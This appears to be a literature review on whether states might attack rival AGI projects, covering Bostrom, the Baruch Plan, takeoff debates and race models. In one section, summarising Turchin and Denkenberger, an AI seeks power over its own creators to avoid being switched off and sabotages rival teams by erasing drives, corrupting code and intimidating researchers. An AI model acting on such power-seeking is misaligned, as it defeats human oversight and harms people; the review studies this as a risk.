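A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. For Bostrom, this could be a tyranny, a democracy, an AI or even a strong set of effectively enforced global norms. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton, and Bostrom gives the United States after 1945 as an example of a country that may have had this chance. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any foreign nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its bombs as a bargaining chip for "a veto-less United Nations with a nuclear monopoly".

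In the main text, Bostrom names Russell and von Neumann as advocates of "launching or threatening a first strike", which treats two different positions as one. In an endnote, he separates Russell's ultimatum from von Neumann's supposed remark. He suggests there that von Neumann may have made the remark to impress anti-communist hawks, and that nobody can know whether he would really have launched a strike. The endnote fits the evidence from the 1940s much better than the main text.

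Bostrom thought several human traits discourage leaders from seizing total power. Most people and governments value additional resources less as they get more, so a state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. People also refuse to do some things whatever the benefit, and they hesitate over irreversible and unprecedented actions because revolutions often disappoint those who start them.

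Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 take power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could push out the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could push out the remaining 15, so each of the original 100 has a reason to keep the existing rules.

An AI might have none of these inhibitions. It might value every additional resource as much as the last, judge the results of a takeover more accurately, and act as one agent with nobody inside to betray it. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a superintelligent AI would do. But a government with an obedient AI is still a group of people, and most of the inhibitions would apply to it. Bostrom accepts that the group's members could still fear betrayal, though he adds that the group might by then have new ways to make them keep an agreement.

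His argument about losses applies to governments as well. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have brought almost unthinkable losses even during the American monopoly, but a larger technological lead could greatly reduce them. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without injuring anyone, and thinks it would find a first strike "a lot more tempting". He calls such superiority "almost magical". Neither chapter examines whether a country could achieve it against nuclear powers, and Fearon's later doubts about disarming strikes apply to that question.

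Bostrom considers how conquest becomes easier only from the leader's point of view. A rival that accepted his reasoning would have less reason to trust the leader to show restraint, and so more reason to act before the leader's technology made conquest easy.

It is also doubtful that the United States ever had a decisive strategic advantage. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on the book, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it, and it might have overrun the rest of Europe.

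The size of the American arsenal supports that reply. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy, reports that the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. It also reports that Secretary of State Byrnes began to favour international control after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. If the monopoly could not even win diplomatic concessions, the United States did not have the decisive strategic advantage Bostrom was writing about. That is a simpler reason than his for doubting that American restraint shows how a state with such an advantage would act.

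### Seizing a rival's project or striking first

In a short passage in Chapter 5, Bostrom discussed what governments might do before any project succeeds. He expected them to nationalise promising projects at home. A powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest. If it could not acquire a project, it "might instead destroy it, especially if the host country lacks an effective deterrent".

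This describes a preventive attack, though Bostrom does not use the term. He has good reason to mention destruction last, since a working project is worth more to a state than a destroyed one. His condition about deterrence matters because the countries most likely to lead in AI include some with nuclear weapons, whose projects would be especially dangerous to attack.

A government can only seize or destroy a project it knows about. In 2014, intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking hard for promising AI projects. Bostrom thought AI research required only a personal computer, so a state would need very extensive surveillance to prevent all of it. Watching the few best-funded projects would be easier, and agencies could find most serious researchers through their publications, conference talks and contacts. They might still miss a secret project disguised as ordinary software development,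 or a sudden breakthrough. Leaders might also ignore a correct warning. President Roosevelt remained sceptical about the atomic bomb even after the Manhattan Project had reached full scale.

A government that expects a fast takeoff would have to attack on weaker evidence than one that expects a slower takeoff, because it must act before the target has built anything that proves the danger. A slow takeoff would leave plenty of time for news of it to spread and for states to negotiate. In a moderate takeoff, a small group might keep its project secret, but the host state or a dominant foreign power could shut the project down if it found out. Nobody could respond once a fast takeoff began, though Bostrom wrote that an outsider might intervene beforehand if it believed that a project was "closing in on success".

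In a paragraph in chapter 14, Bostrom described two nations racing for superintelligence, with one visibly pulling ahead. If the winner takes everything, the laggard might attack "rather than passively await defeat". The leader might foresee this and strike first, a problem known as crisis instability. Bostrom warned that a clash between powerful states "could be bloody". He also thought that a limited attack on the AI project might start a larger war, or might be impossible if the host country had taken precautions. In an endnote, he pointed out that dispersing a project's staff offers some protection against attack but makes defections, leaks and kidnappings harder to prevent. In another, he suggested that the war might itself threaten humanity's survival, especially after a large arms build-up.

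Bostrom thus raises the possibility of an attack by a laggard, but the two chapters leave out most of what a reader would need to judge how likely it is. He does not explain how the laggard would know that its position was hopeless, or when it would prefer an attack to theft or a bargain. Nor does he discuss whether nuclear weapons might make the laggard secure enough to wait. His paragraph on such an attack directly follows a summary of the 2013 race model, in which no team can attack, but he does not connect the two. In his chapter 5 example, the rival continues its research until the leader is ready to disable it.

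Bostrom was probably brief partly because he thought fighting was the smaller problem. In discussing competition between companies and academic teams, he wrote that most of the expected harm from competition comes from "the downgrade of precaution", not battle. He gave no estimate of either harm. The two are hard to separate, because a leader that fears an attack has another reason to hurry and neglect safety.

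### The Baruch Plan as a model for shared control

In chapter 5, Bostrom describes the Baruch Plan as a version of the "benign" way for a leader to use its monopoly. If the plan could have worked, there would be more hope that states could share control of AI and so remove a laggard's reason to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe, working at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, studied the plan for this kind of lesson. Their most encouraging finding is that governments took such a radical scheme seriously at all. But the world had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, the war had discredited ordinary politics, and the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control. AI may not produce a comparable public demonstration of danger before states have to decide what to do about it.

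The plan was much less workable than Bostrom's short description suggests. The Acheson-Lilienthal version relied on treating reactor fuel so that countries could not use it in bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is not technically possible. The consultants also did not settle whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. This is a large omission in a model for a singleton, because an agency with the world's only nuclear weapons would be very different from one that owned only mines and reactors.

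Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in Baruch's version a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. The early survey of Soviet resources would also have been useful to anyone planning an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a conflict between transparency and security may have made international control impossible. A state that fears a preventive attack has especially good reason to hide what an inspector needs to see.

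Bostrom did not think sharing would be easy. He cited President Reagan's 1986 offer to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan, since the Americans were unwilling to share even their milking technology. Bostrom concluded that states might need a close and trusting relationship before they could cooperate on something so important.

In chapter 14, Bostrom proposed that countries agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before anyone knows who is ahead. A country that does not know whether it will be first has a selfish reason to support sharing, and that reason weakens as a clear leader emerges. The Baruch Plan came too late for this, because the Americans already had the bomb. But Bostrom doubted that states would agree to a formal worldwide project before they widely recognised the prospect of superintelligence. For the time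 being, he preferred a general moral commitment to develop it for the common good.

Bostrom also hoped that the size of the gains would make sharing attractive. The universe may contain more than one empty galaxy for each living person, and most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. States could agree in advance that if one country's economy ever exceeded, say, 90 percent of world output, it would divide the excess equally among everyone. A lagging state that trusted this promise would have less reason to fight. The promise would have less effect on a government that cares about its rank, and Bostrom notes that no amount of resources can satisfy several people who each want to be the richest.

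States could also aim for less than a singleton. The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws one lesson for superintelligence from this history, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Partial measures can reduce the number of competitors and slow them, but the strongest states might still race each other.

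### The Baruch Plan as a warning

Bostrom presents the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning about what happens when states do not share control. In his account, Stalin rejected the plan because it would have removed the veto. Mutual suspicion then hardened into the Cold War, and a costly and dangerous arms race followed.

Zaidi and Dafoe's history makes the plan's failure look less like a missed opportunity. They call it "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American bomb programme. Both countries kept working on their weapons during the negotiations, so the plan's rejection did not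 start the arms race, though it may have deepened their suspicion.

The dispute over the veto was also less important than Bostrom implies. Several American critics of Baruch argued at the time that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could respond however they chose, including by going to war, whether or not the Security Council approved. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was probably worthless. If a nuclear power broke an AI treaty, the others would likewise have little to threaten except war.

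The Baruch Plan was badly managed. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and Baruch appointed friends who knew little about atomic matters. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably still not have saved international control without radically different historical circumstances.

The precedent is weak as a warning about preventive war. The failure of sharing led to a build-up to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, but neither side attacked the other's programme. The laggard caught up, and eventually both countries could retaliate after a first strike. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic benefit after that point, but they see no such limit for AI. If there is none, a laggard could not make itself safe just by reaching a certain level, and the AI race could remain dangerous for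 longer than the nuclear one did.

They caution that the episode is a single case and that historians know much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones. Even so, the episode is better evidence of how governments negotiate over a dangerous technology than of how such negotiations must end.

### Whether others would let a leader get so far ahead

Bostrom's critics questioned whether one project could become more powerful than everyone else combined. In the 2014 reading group, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget and asked how much more productive AI would have to make it. A 10,000-fold increase would raise its output to the equivalent of 10 trillion dollars, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. A 1,000-fold increase would raise it to one trillion, less than the world's military spending.

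One participant objected that the team would not need most of the world's wealth if it could steal from others or defeat the most important armies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in people and equipment. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its assets "confiscated by force" than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

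Christiano's argument is strong for a company, since its government can send police and soldiers to its offices. Bostrom had also mentioned expropriation as a danger for the leading project. But a state has its own army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, so other states that tried to confiscate its AI would be starting a war. Applied to states, Christiano's reasoning suggests that rivals might use force while they still have more of it, but it does not show that they would succeed.

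Christiano conceded that very fast progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it surprised most of the world. The value of different resources might also change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became the most important activity in the economy, a company might go from holding 0.01 percent of the world's resources to holding 90 percent. He thought this unlikely and expected clearer communication to make it even less likely. Better information would give governments more time to prepare and reach agreements, but it would also show those behind which project to fear.

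### Whether a slower takeoff would prevent domination

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain a decisive lead even without a fast takeoff, contrary to what many people who doubted a fast takeoff had concluded. He assumed that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution had, but 10 to 100 times faster. He believed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world, because new ships and aircraft repeatedly made older ones useless. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times.

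Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries while using everyone else's published work, so it would not need to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate the world in this way at 30 percent or more.

Christiano answered that successful projects would have to trade with the rest of the economy, because a project that kept everything to itself would lose access to other people's private innovations and to the physical equipment it needed. Others suggested that a company could keep that access by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it worked. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

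Some months later he found a more basic mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 a year, which puts it three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas put it only about four months ahead, and it would need 900 to keep its three-year lead. General progress therefore shortens the lead unless the leader produces a large share of that progress.

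Kokotajlo's correction also explains why Shulman and Armstrong's leader could turn six months into ten years. They assumed that the leader's research sped up before its rival's did. If both speed up together because they share most of the same knowledge, the leader gains far less. Its gain therefore depends on how much of the acceleration it can keep to itself. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if, for example, one company did 30 percent of the most important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he remained doubtful about companies.

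Neither of them made an attack by rival states central to the debate, but the possibility came up when they discussed coalitions. One objection to Kokotajlo was that the countries that had fallen behind could unite and cut the leader off from their technology. He replied that this would require a universal embargo, and that a coalition powerful enough to enforce one could simply annex the leading project or shut it down. That might take only a change in the law if the project belonged to a company, but it would mean war if the project belonged to a nuclear-armed state. A takeoff lasting years would give both the coalition and its target time to prepare.

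## 2015 to 2019: how AI governance writing treated attack by rival states

By 2019, when Kokotajlo and Christiano were debating slow takeoffs, governments had begun to describe AI as a source of national power. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to build a world-leading AI industry by 2030. That September Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. Like Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology, this was hard to believe.

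Between 2015 and 2019, research groups in Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere were writing about how to govern advanced AI. Many members thought the first AGI might determine who holds power in the world, which would give a lagging state an obvious reason to attack a rival's project. Few discussed such an attack, and those who did usually gave it a paragraph or two. They disagreed about who would strike and when, and most of the remedies they proposed were better suited to other dangers.

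### First strikes with nanotechnology

Two of the relevant texts came from the Foresight Institute, whose conference Gubrud had written for in 1997. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) looks for ways to make nanotechnology and AGI safer without giving anyone central control. (Miller is Mark Miller, who works on computer security, not the economist James Miller.) Its discussion of a first strike concerns nanotechnology.

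Engineers could probably design and simulate advanced nanotechnology long before anyone could build it. Peterson and her co-authors hoped that people would use the interval to design a shared version of Drexler's active shield. It would be a network of automatic monitors that watched each other and everyone else, and revealed to humans only information that met criteria agreed in advance. The network would hold a monopoly of force and act physically against violations early. This was much like the way Baruch had wanted his punishments to work, but no committee would order them. All parties would switch the network on at the same time, so that nobody had to trust a single institution.

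The interval also creates a danger that one side will be ready to deploy its designs first and decide to attack its competitors. Each side would also have to fear being attacked, a case of crisis instability that Peterson and colleagues call a "Hobbesian Trap", a term they take from the psychologist Steven Pinker. They wrote that they saw "no simple answer to this challenge."

They did not apply the trap to AGI. They agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely and more dangerous than a slow one, and that a single AGI might then take over the world. But they disagreed with his plan to give that AGI the right goals. They reasoned that designers who can control an AGI well enough to choose its goals can also prevent it from taking over, and can release many such systems to serve different owners. The systems would check one another, as the branches of government do under the US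 constitution.

Sharing the first AGI would depend on the people who control it, who would gain the most by keeping it to themselves. A laggard deciding whether to attack would face the commitment problem again, because it would have to believe beforehand that a government that had just won the race would hand the technology to its rivals. The side that can deploy AGI first is in the same position as the side with the first working nanotechnology, so the trap should apply to AGI as well.

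Peterson and colleagues also wanted the world to move to software that is mathematically proven secure, because such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. They doubted that people would adopt it, since companies tend to reject a security measure that costs even 3 percent more. If a leading AGI project did adopt it, the project would be harder for rivals to sabotage remotely, but also harder to steal from. A rival that had fallen behind and could not rely on spies as the Soviet Union had might have to choose between using force and accepting defeat.

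### Suspicion as a reason to attack

In 2018 the Foresight Institute held a meeting with participants from most of the organisations then working on AI safety. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, has one paragraph on attack by rivals. It argues that the closer one actor comes to AGI, the stronger the incentive for others to prevent it from deploying the system, "potentially at all costs". Even a suspicion that the actor is close would create this incentive. The leader could promise that its AI was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would struggle to prove this technically, and rivals with different values might not want what it considers beneficial. AGI could therefore make nuclear war more likely before anyone had built it.

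In this account the laggard attacks before the leader succeeds. The argument resembles Bostrom's 2014 paragraph, but Bostrom's laggard can see its rival pulling ahead, while Duettmann and colleagues expected states to know much less. Like Shulman and Armstrong, they thought AI research was much harder to monitor than a bomb programme, and they doubted that anyone could reliably track every project. A state might therefore miss the project it most needed to stop, or attack one that was years from success.

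They also thought that small groups might eventually be able to build AGI, because the cost of AI development was falling and researchers shared many of their models openly. If so, an attack on one project would achieve little, since others would carry on. The case for attacking is strongest when only a few large, expensive projects can build AGI.

The white paper cites a 2017 survey by Seth Baum that found 45 projects trying to build AGI. Just over half were in the United States, and almost all the rest were in countries allied with it. The few in China and Russia had strong ties to Western organisations or to academics abroad. Most of the 45 belonged to universities or companies, and many shared staff or worked together, which Baum took as a sign of a fairly cooperative field. The locations also meant that a Russian government trying to stop AGI by force would have had to attack American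 companies and universities, while the United States would have had very few projects in rival states to attack.

Elsewhere in the white paper, Duettmann and colleagues drew a lesson from the 2013 race model that conflicts with their warning about attack. They suggested that if one team is far ahead, telling the others can reduce the risk, because the leader knows it has time to be careful. That may be true if the others can only race, but if they can also attack, they learn from the announcement which project to fear and that they have little time to act. A leader would have to weigh the danger of an accident, which favors disclosing a large lead, against the danger of an attack, which favors hiding it.

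### The chess argument

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter in a 2018 volume edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, also saw the weaker state as the likely attacker. They thought governments would classify a self-improving AI as a cyberweapon. A rival state might launch preventive cyberattacks or even nuclear strikes against a project that looked likely to succeed, including one owned by a private company. They named Russia and, to a lesser extent, China as countries that were behind in AI and might conclude that they would "lose everything" if an enemy succeeded. The targets could include AI facilities, chip factories and scientists.

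The mention of private projects is useful because most AGI research at the time was private. A company might see itself as competing with other companies while a foreign government saw it as part of the American state. Its managers could not deter an attack themselves and might not expect one. Turchin and Denkenberger thought project leaders who understood the danger might work in secret, which could help or harm their work on safety. If Duettmann and colleagues were right about suspicion, secrecy could also make rivals more afraid.

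Turchin and Denkenberger supported their prediction with a rule from the chess champion Garry Kasparov that the side losing its advantage must attack. The rule fits the superpower in Gubrud's paper, which has a large arsenal and sees a competitor catching up. It fits less well for a state that is behind in AI, such as Russia, which had no AI advantage to lose but did have nuclear forces that a rival's AGI might one day make useless.

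Chess is also a poor model for the decision to attack. In chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over, and a player who attacks and fails loses no more than one who is slowly worn down. A state that attacks a nuclear power and fails could lose its cities, when it might otherwise have lost only influence. The prediction therefore holds only if the state is nearly certain that a rival's AGI would be as bad as nuclear retaliation. Turchin and Denkenberger discussed mutual deterrence between future AIs, but not whether American nuclear weapons would deter Russia from attacking.

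A lagging state that feared retaliation might prefer sabotage. Duettmann and colleagues noted in their chapter on computer security that little deters states from using cyberweapons, because the victim may not be able to tell who attacked and escalation would hurt the attacker less than it would with nuclear weapons. They were writing about attacks on infrastructure such as the electric grid, but a lagging state could apply the same reasoning to a rival's AI project.

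### When the leading AI attacks

Most of Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter is about attacks by an AI rather than attacks on an AI project. They argued that any AI with goals covering the whole Earth, even kind ones, will seek power over everyone who could interfere, a tendency they called a militarization drive. The AI's possible enemies include nation states, its own creators (who might switch it off), and other teams (who might build a competing AI).

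Turchin and Denkenberger described a scenario in which the leading team attacks those behind it, after its AI has started to improve itself. They thought stopping other teams would probably be more urgent for the AI than disarming states, since a second AI could be much harder to fight than a government. The AI might begin with fairly minor sabotage, such as erasing hard drives, putting errors into code or intimidating researchers with late-night phone calls.

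How urgent this is depends on how soon a second AI would appear. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined 1,000 teams succeeding at random times within one year, and estimated that the second AI would follow the first after about eight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average gap is nearly nine hours, and half the time it would be less than about six. But they admitted that most of the roughly 1,000 AI teams were not working on AGI. With the 45 projects in Baum's survey, the average gap would be about eight days, or about eleven weeks if their successes were spread over ten years instead of one. An AI that improves itself within days would have plenty of time to act before a rival appeared if the gap were eleven weeks, but might have very little if it were nine hours.

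A second team that learned of the first team's success might start its own AI before it was ready. Turchin and Denkenberger treated this as a cause of wars between AIs. A laggard that is only slightly behind could also do this instead of attacking, though it would be dangerous for everybody else. This option isn't open to a laggard that is years behind, because it has no AI to start.

They expected the worst fighting when the sides were close in strength. An AI with an enormous advantage might disarm its enemies without killing anyone, while an early, weaker AI might have to use cruder methods and could provoke a nuclear war. This is close to Gubrud's view that equals are more dangerous than a single dominant power. By this reasoning, a slow takeoff could lead to a more destructive war, although many writers considered it safer because it gives people time to correct mistakes.

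Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that earlier writers had neglected the subject because most of them assumed the first superintelligent AI would be so much stronger than its rivals that it could win with very little force, which they did not think of as military action. The victims would see it differently, since they would lose all influence over the future. The assumption probably explains why people wrote little about war after the first AI succeeds, but it doesn't explain why they wrote so little about an attack beforehand, because the stronger the first AI is expected to be, the more reason a rival that is behind has to stop it.

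### Offensive realism

Political scientists already had a theory that seems to predict such attacks, John Mearsheimer's offensive realism. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, in the same volume, used this theory to examine AI and global hegemony. Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World* summarises the theory: no authority stands above states, so they are locked in an unlimited struggle for power and constantly try to gain more of it to be safe. Snyder considered the theory a major advance but objected to its pessimism.

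Tinnirello's abstract describes a "strong likelihood that AI will be used for war". It also cites Bostrom's common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. If states behave as Mearsheimer believes, they have little reason to follow that principle. A state that shared its AI would lose power relative to others, and it could not be sure they would share theirs.

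Under offensive realism, both the leader and the laggard in an AGI race have a motive to attack. Mearsheimer thought a state could dominate the whole world only if it gained clear nuclear superiority, which he considered very unlikely. A decisive strategic advantage would be at least equivalent to that superiority. A laggard that accepts the theory cannot rely on the leader's good intentions, and the leader has a reason to disable its competitors while it can. But Mearsheimer's states weigh the consequences before attacking, so whether either side attacks, and which moves first, depends on how much the attacker would expect to lose.

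*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an online essay, imagines two countries, a Hegemon and a Challenger, that are both trying to develop AGI and that seek relative power as Mearsheimer's offensive realism describes. It nevertheless concludes that aligned AGI, meaning AGI that does what its developers intend, would not greatly increase the probability of conflict. Offensive realism can therefore predict preventive war only with further assumptions about nuclear deterrence, the speed of AI progress and what each side can see.

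### What the remedies would do for a laggard

To prevent an attack by a state that is behind in the race, a proposal has to make that state less afraid of losing or make an attack less likely to benefit it. Many proposals from these years dealt mainly with accidents or careless racing.

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a Benevolent AGI Treaty under the United Nations, with a global task force that might monitor research and enforce safety rules. As in 1946, the difficulty is what the task force would do if a nuclear power refused to comply. Participants in Foresight's 2017 meeting had already observed that such a body's decisions carry little force unless states have a reason to obey them. They also thought that inspectors could monitor hardware fairly easily but would struggle to enforce limits on software.

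Duettmann and colleagues relied more on personal trust. They wanted a community of experts and decision-makers who knew each other well enough to coordinate quickly in a crisis, and they thought plans made five to ten years before a struggle over AGI could change its course. They considered talks between the American and Chinese armed forces unrealistic and had little confidence in governments, so they recommended informal meetings between individuals. They also suggested using films, since American films about nuclear war had influenced politics. The institute's next report, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* (Duettmann 2019), continued this approach.

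Such contacts might correct exaggerated fears. The white paper describes how experts on both sides can make foreign documents sound more alarming when translating them, to gain attention, and how each country's claims then encourage similar claims in the other. But researchers who trust each other cannot tell their governments what a secret project is doing, and a government that suspects such a project has the strongest motive to attack.

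The white paper also praises OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. This is the opposite of a preventive attack. A state could make a similar promise, but only if it considered the leader's values acceptable and expected a share of the results. The United States and China would have found both conditions hard to meet.

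Turchin and Denkenberger listed four peaceful alternatives:

- a global ban on creating AI;
- an "AI nanny", a limited superintelligence under international control that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one;
- many AIs that balance each other;
- AIs whose goals stay fixed, so that they do not develop a drive for power.

A ban or a nanny would leave no country in the lead for a laggard to fear, but states would have to agree on it first. Any country left out of the nanny project would also have a reason to attack it. Having many AIs would help if different states had systems of similar strength, but would do little if one country owned most of them. AIs with fixed goals would not reassure a laggard that mainly feared the government that owned them. Turchin and Denkenberger recognised this problem in general terms, writing that the owners of a perfectly aligned AI would probably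 still use it to try to dominate the world.

### Openness, rhetoric and vulnerability

Several better-known works of the period discussed related issues but focused on other topics. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked how much AI developers should publish. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but that publishing source code and scientific results could make the race closer. The winner might then have to skip any precaution that would slow it down.

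His concern was the same loss of safety that he and his co-authors had modelled in 2013. The possibility of attack complicates the advice, because a laggard that can copy published work has less to fear from the leader and less reason to attack it. Scientific openness might therefore lower the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and increase the risk of conflict. They preferred to present AI as a shared project. Duettmann and colleagues agreed that this might help but doubted that it would outweigh the strong incentives to compete. The warning about race rhetoric matters more if suspicion alone is enough to cause an attack, because a government decides according to what it believes the winner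 will gain. If people keep telling it that the loser will lose everything, it may act on that belief whether or not it is true. The literature on decisive strategic advantage can encourage this belief as much as politicians' speeches can.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the Oxford centre Dafoe directed, contains the most exact reference to preventive war in this group. Dafoe, a political scientist, listed preventive war between great powers as an extreme risk, separately from accidental war. He thought that shifts in power, new means of destruction or a large advantage from striking first could each tempt a great power to start such a war. The entry is short because the agenda was meant to set out questions for other researchers, but it made preventive war part of the field's main research programme.

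Bostrom returned to first strikes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers whether some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. In one of his cases, a nuclear power can destroy its rival's weapons and escape retaliation, which creates crisis instability. As in Gubrud's paper, the dangerous technology already exists and the targets are weapons.

For this case, Bostrom proposed much stronger global governance that could settle conflicts between great powers. Such an authority might face the kind of refusal that he had wanted to answer with force in 2002.

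### What security scholars were asking

Specialists in military affairs also wrote about AI and war in these years, but they mostly started from weapons and armed forces. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They compared AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft, and concluded that it could change national security as much as those had. They advised the United States to preserve its technological lead, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Preserving a lead can conflict with reducing that risk, because countries that are behind would fear a lasting lead.

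In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn looked ahead to 2040 and concluded that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without controlling any weapon. Better analysis of sensor data might let a state find the submarines and mobile missiles its rival relies on for retaliation. The state might want this ability only as leverage in negotiations, but its rival could not be sure of that and might feel pressed to use its missiles before losing them.

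Geist and Lohn's scenario could happen without AGI, because enough progress in analysing images and other data would make hidden missiles seem easier to find. They also considered AI systems that advise commanders, which might give bad advice or be deceived by an enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly worried about an AI strategist that tells its government "to strike first now or lose forever". A government could also receive that advice about a rival's AGI project.

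The table compares the works that describe an attack in some detail.

| Work | Attacker | Target | Stage | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peterson and colleagues | The first side able to deploy nanotechnology, or a side that fears it | Rival states | Designs are ready to deploy | A shared defence that everyone switches on together |
| Duettmann and colleagues | Rivals of the leader | The leader and its AGI | Before deployment | Trust and early cooperation |
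| Turchin and Denkenberger, on states | The state that is weaker in AI | The leader's project | Before success | A ban, a joint project or many balanced AIs |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, on AI | The leading AI | Other teams and states | After self-improvement begins | The same, or AIs with fixed goals |
| Bostrom (2019) | Either of two armed rivals | The other's weapons | After the weapons exist | Stronger global governance |
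| Geist and Lohn | Either of two nuclear powers | The other's nuclear forces | When AI seems to threaten retaliation | Institutions that limit nuclear risk |

Only Duettmann and colleagues, and Turchin and Denkenberger, describe a state that has fallen behind attacking a rival's AGI project before it succeeds. Both explain why a state would want to do this but don't estimate whether it would. Besides a motive, a government would need to be able to find the project, do enough damage to change the outcome and survive the response. Geist and Lohn treated the ability to retaliate as central, and giving it the same weight would have improved the discussion of attacks on AGI projects. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, later built a framework of the variables that shape a state's decision to attack.

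## Why the race models left out attack

While a few writers were describing attacks on AGI projects, economists and game theorists were building new mathematical models of the race. In their 2013 model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had given teams no way to damage a rival's project. Most later modellers kept that restriction, including some who modelled rival states instead of teams.

### A contest the weaker team leaves

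Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treated the race as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Two teams each choose how much to invest. If one invests x and the other y, the first team's chance of inventing the dominant AGI is

a × x/(b + x + y),

where a is the best chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c. A team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting to lose money.

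A team breaks even when total investment reaches a/c − b. The team with the higher break-even point can therefore invest until the other would lose money by taking part. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their break-even points are then 5 and 4. The stronger team invests 5 and has a 50 percent chance of success (0.6 × 5/6), and the weaker team invests nothing. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that few teams would ever compete for AGI. They welcomed this because they thought more competitors would make AI harder to control. They advised governments to tax AI and use public procurement to buy it.

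A team in this contest can hurt its rival only by outspending it. It also has no motive to attack, since a team that stays out gets zero whether or not the other succeeds. Naudé and Dimitri wrote in the same paper that the first AGI could dominate the world and suppress any later one, but they did not include that loss in the payoffs, even though a state that dropped out of the research could still have to live under the winner.

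### Players that learn by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. The players race in pairs over many rounds. In each round, a player either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and moves faster. Players earn a small benefit every round and the winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe player may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Some players are always safe, some never are, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

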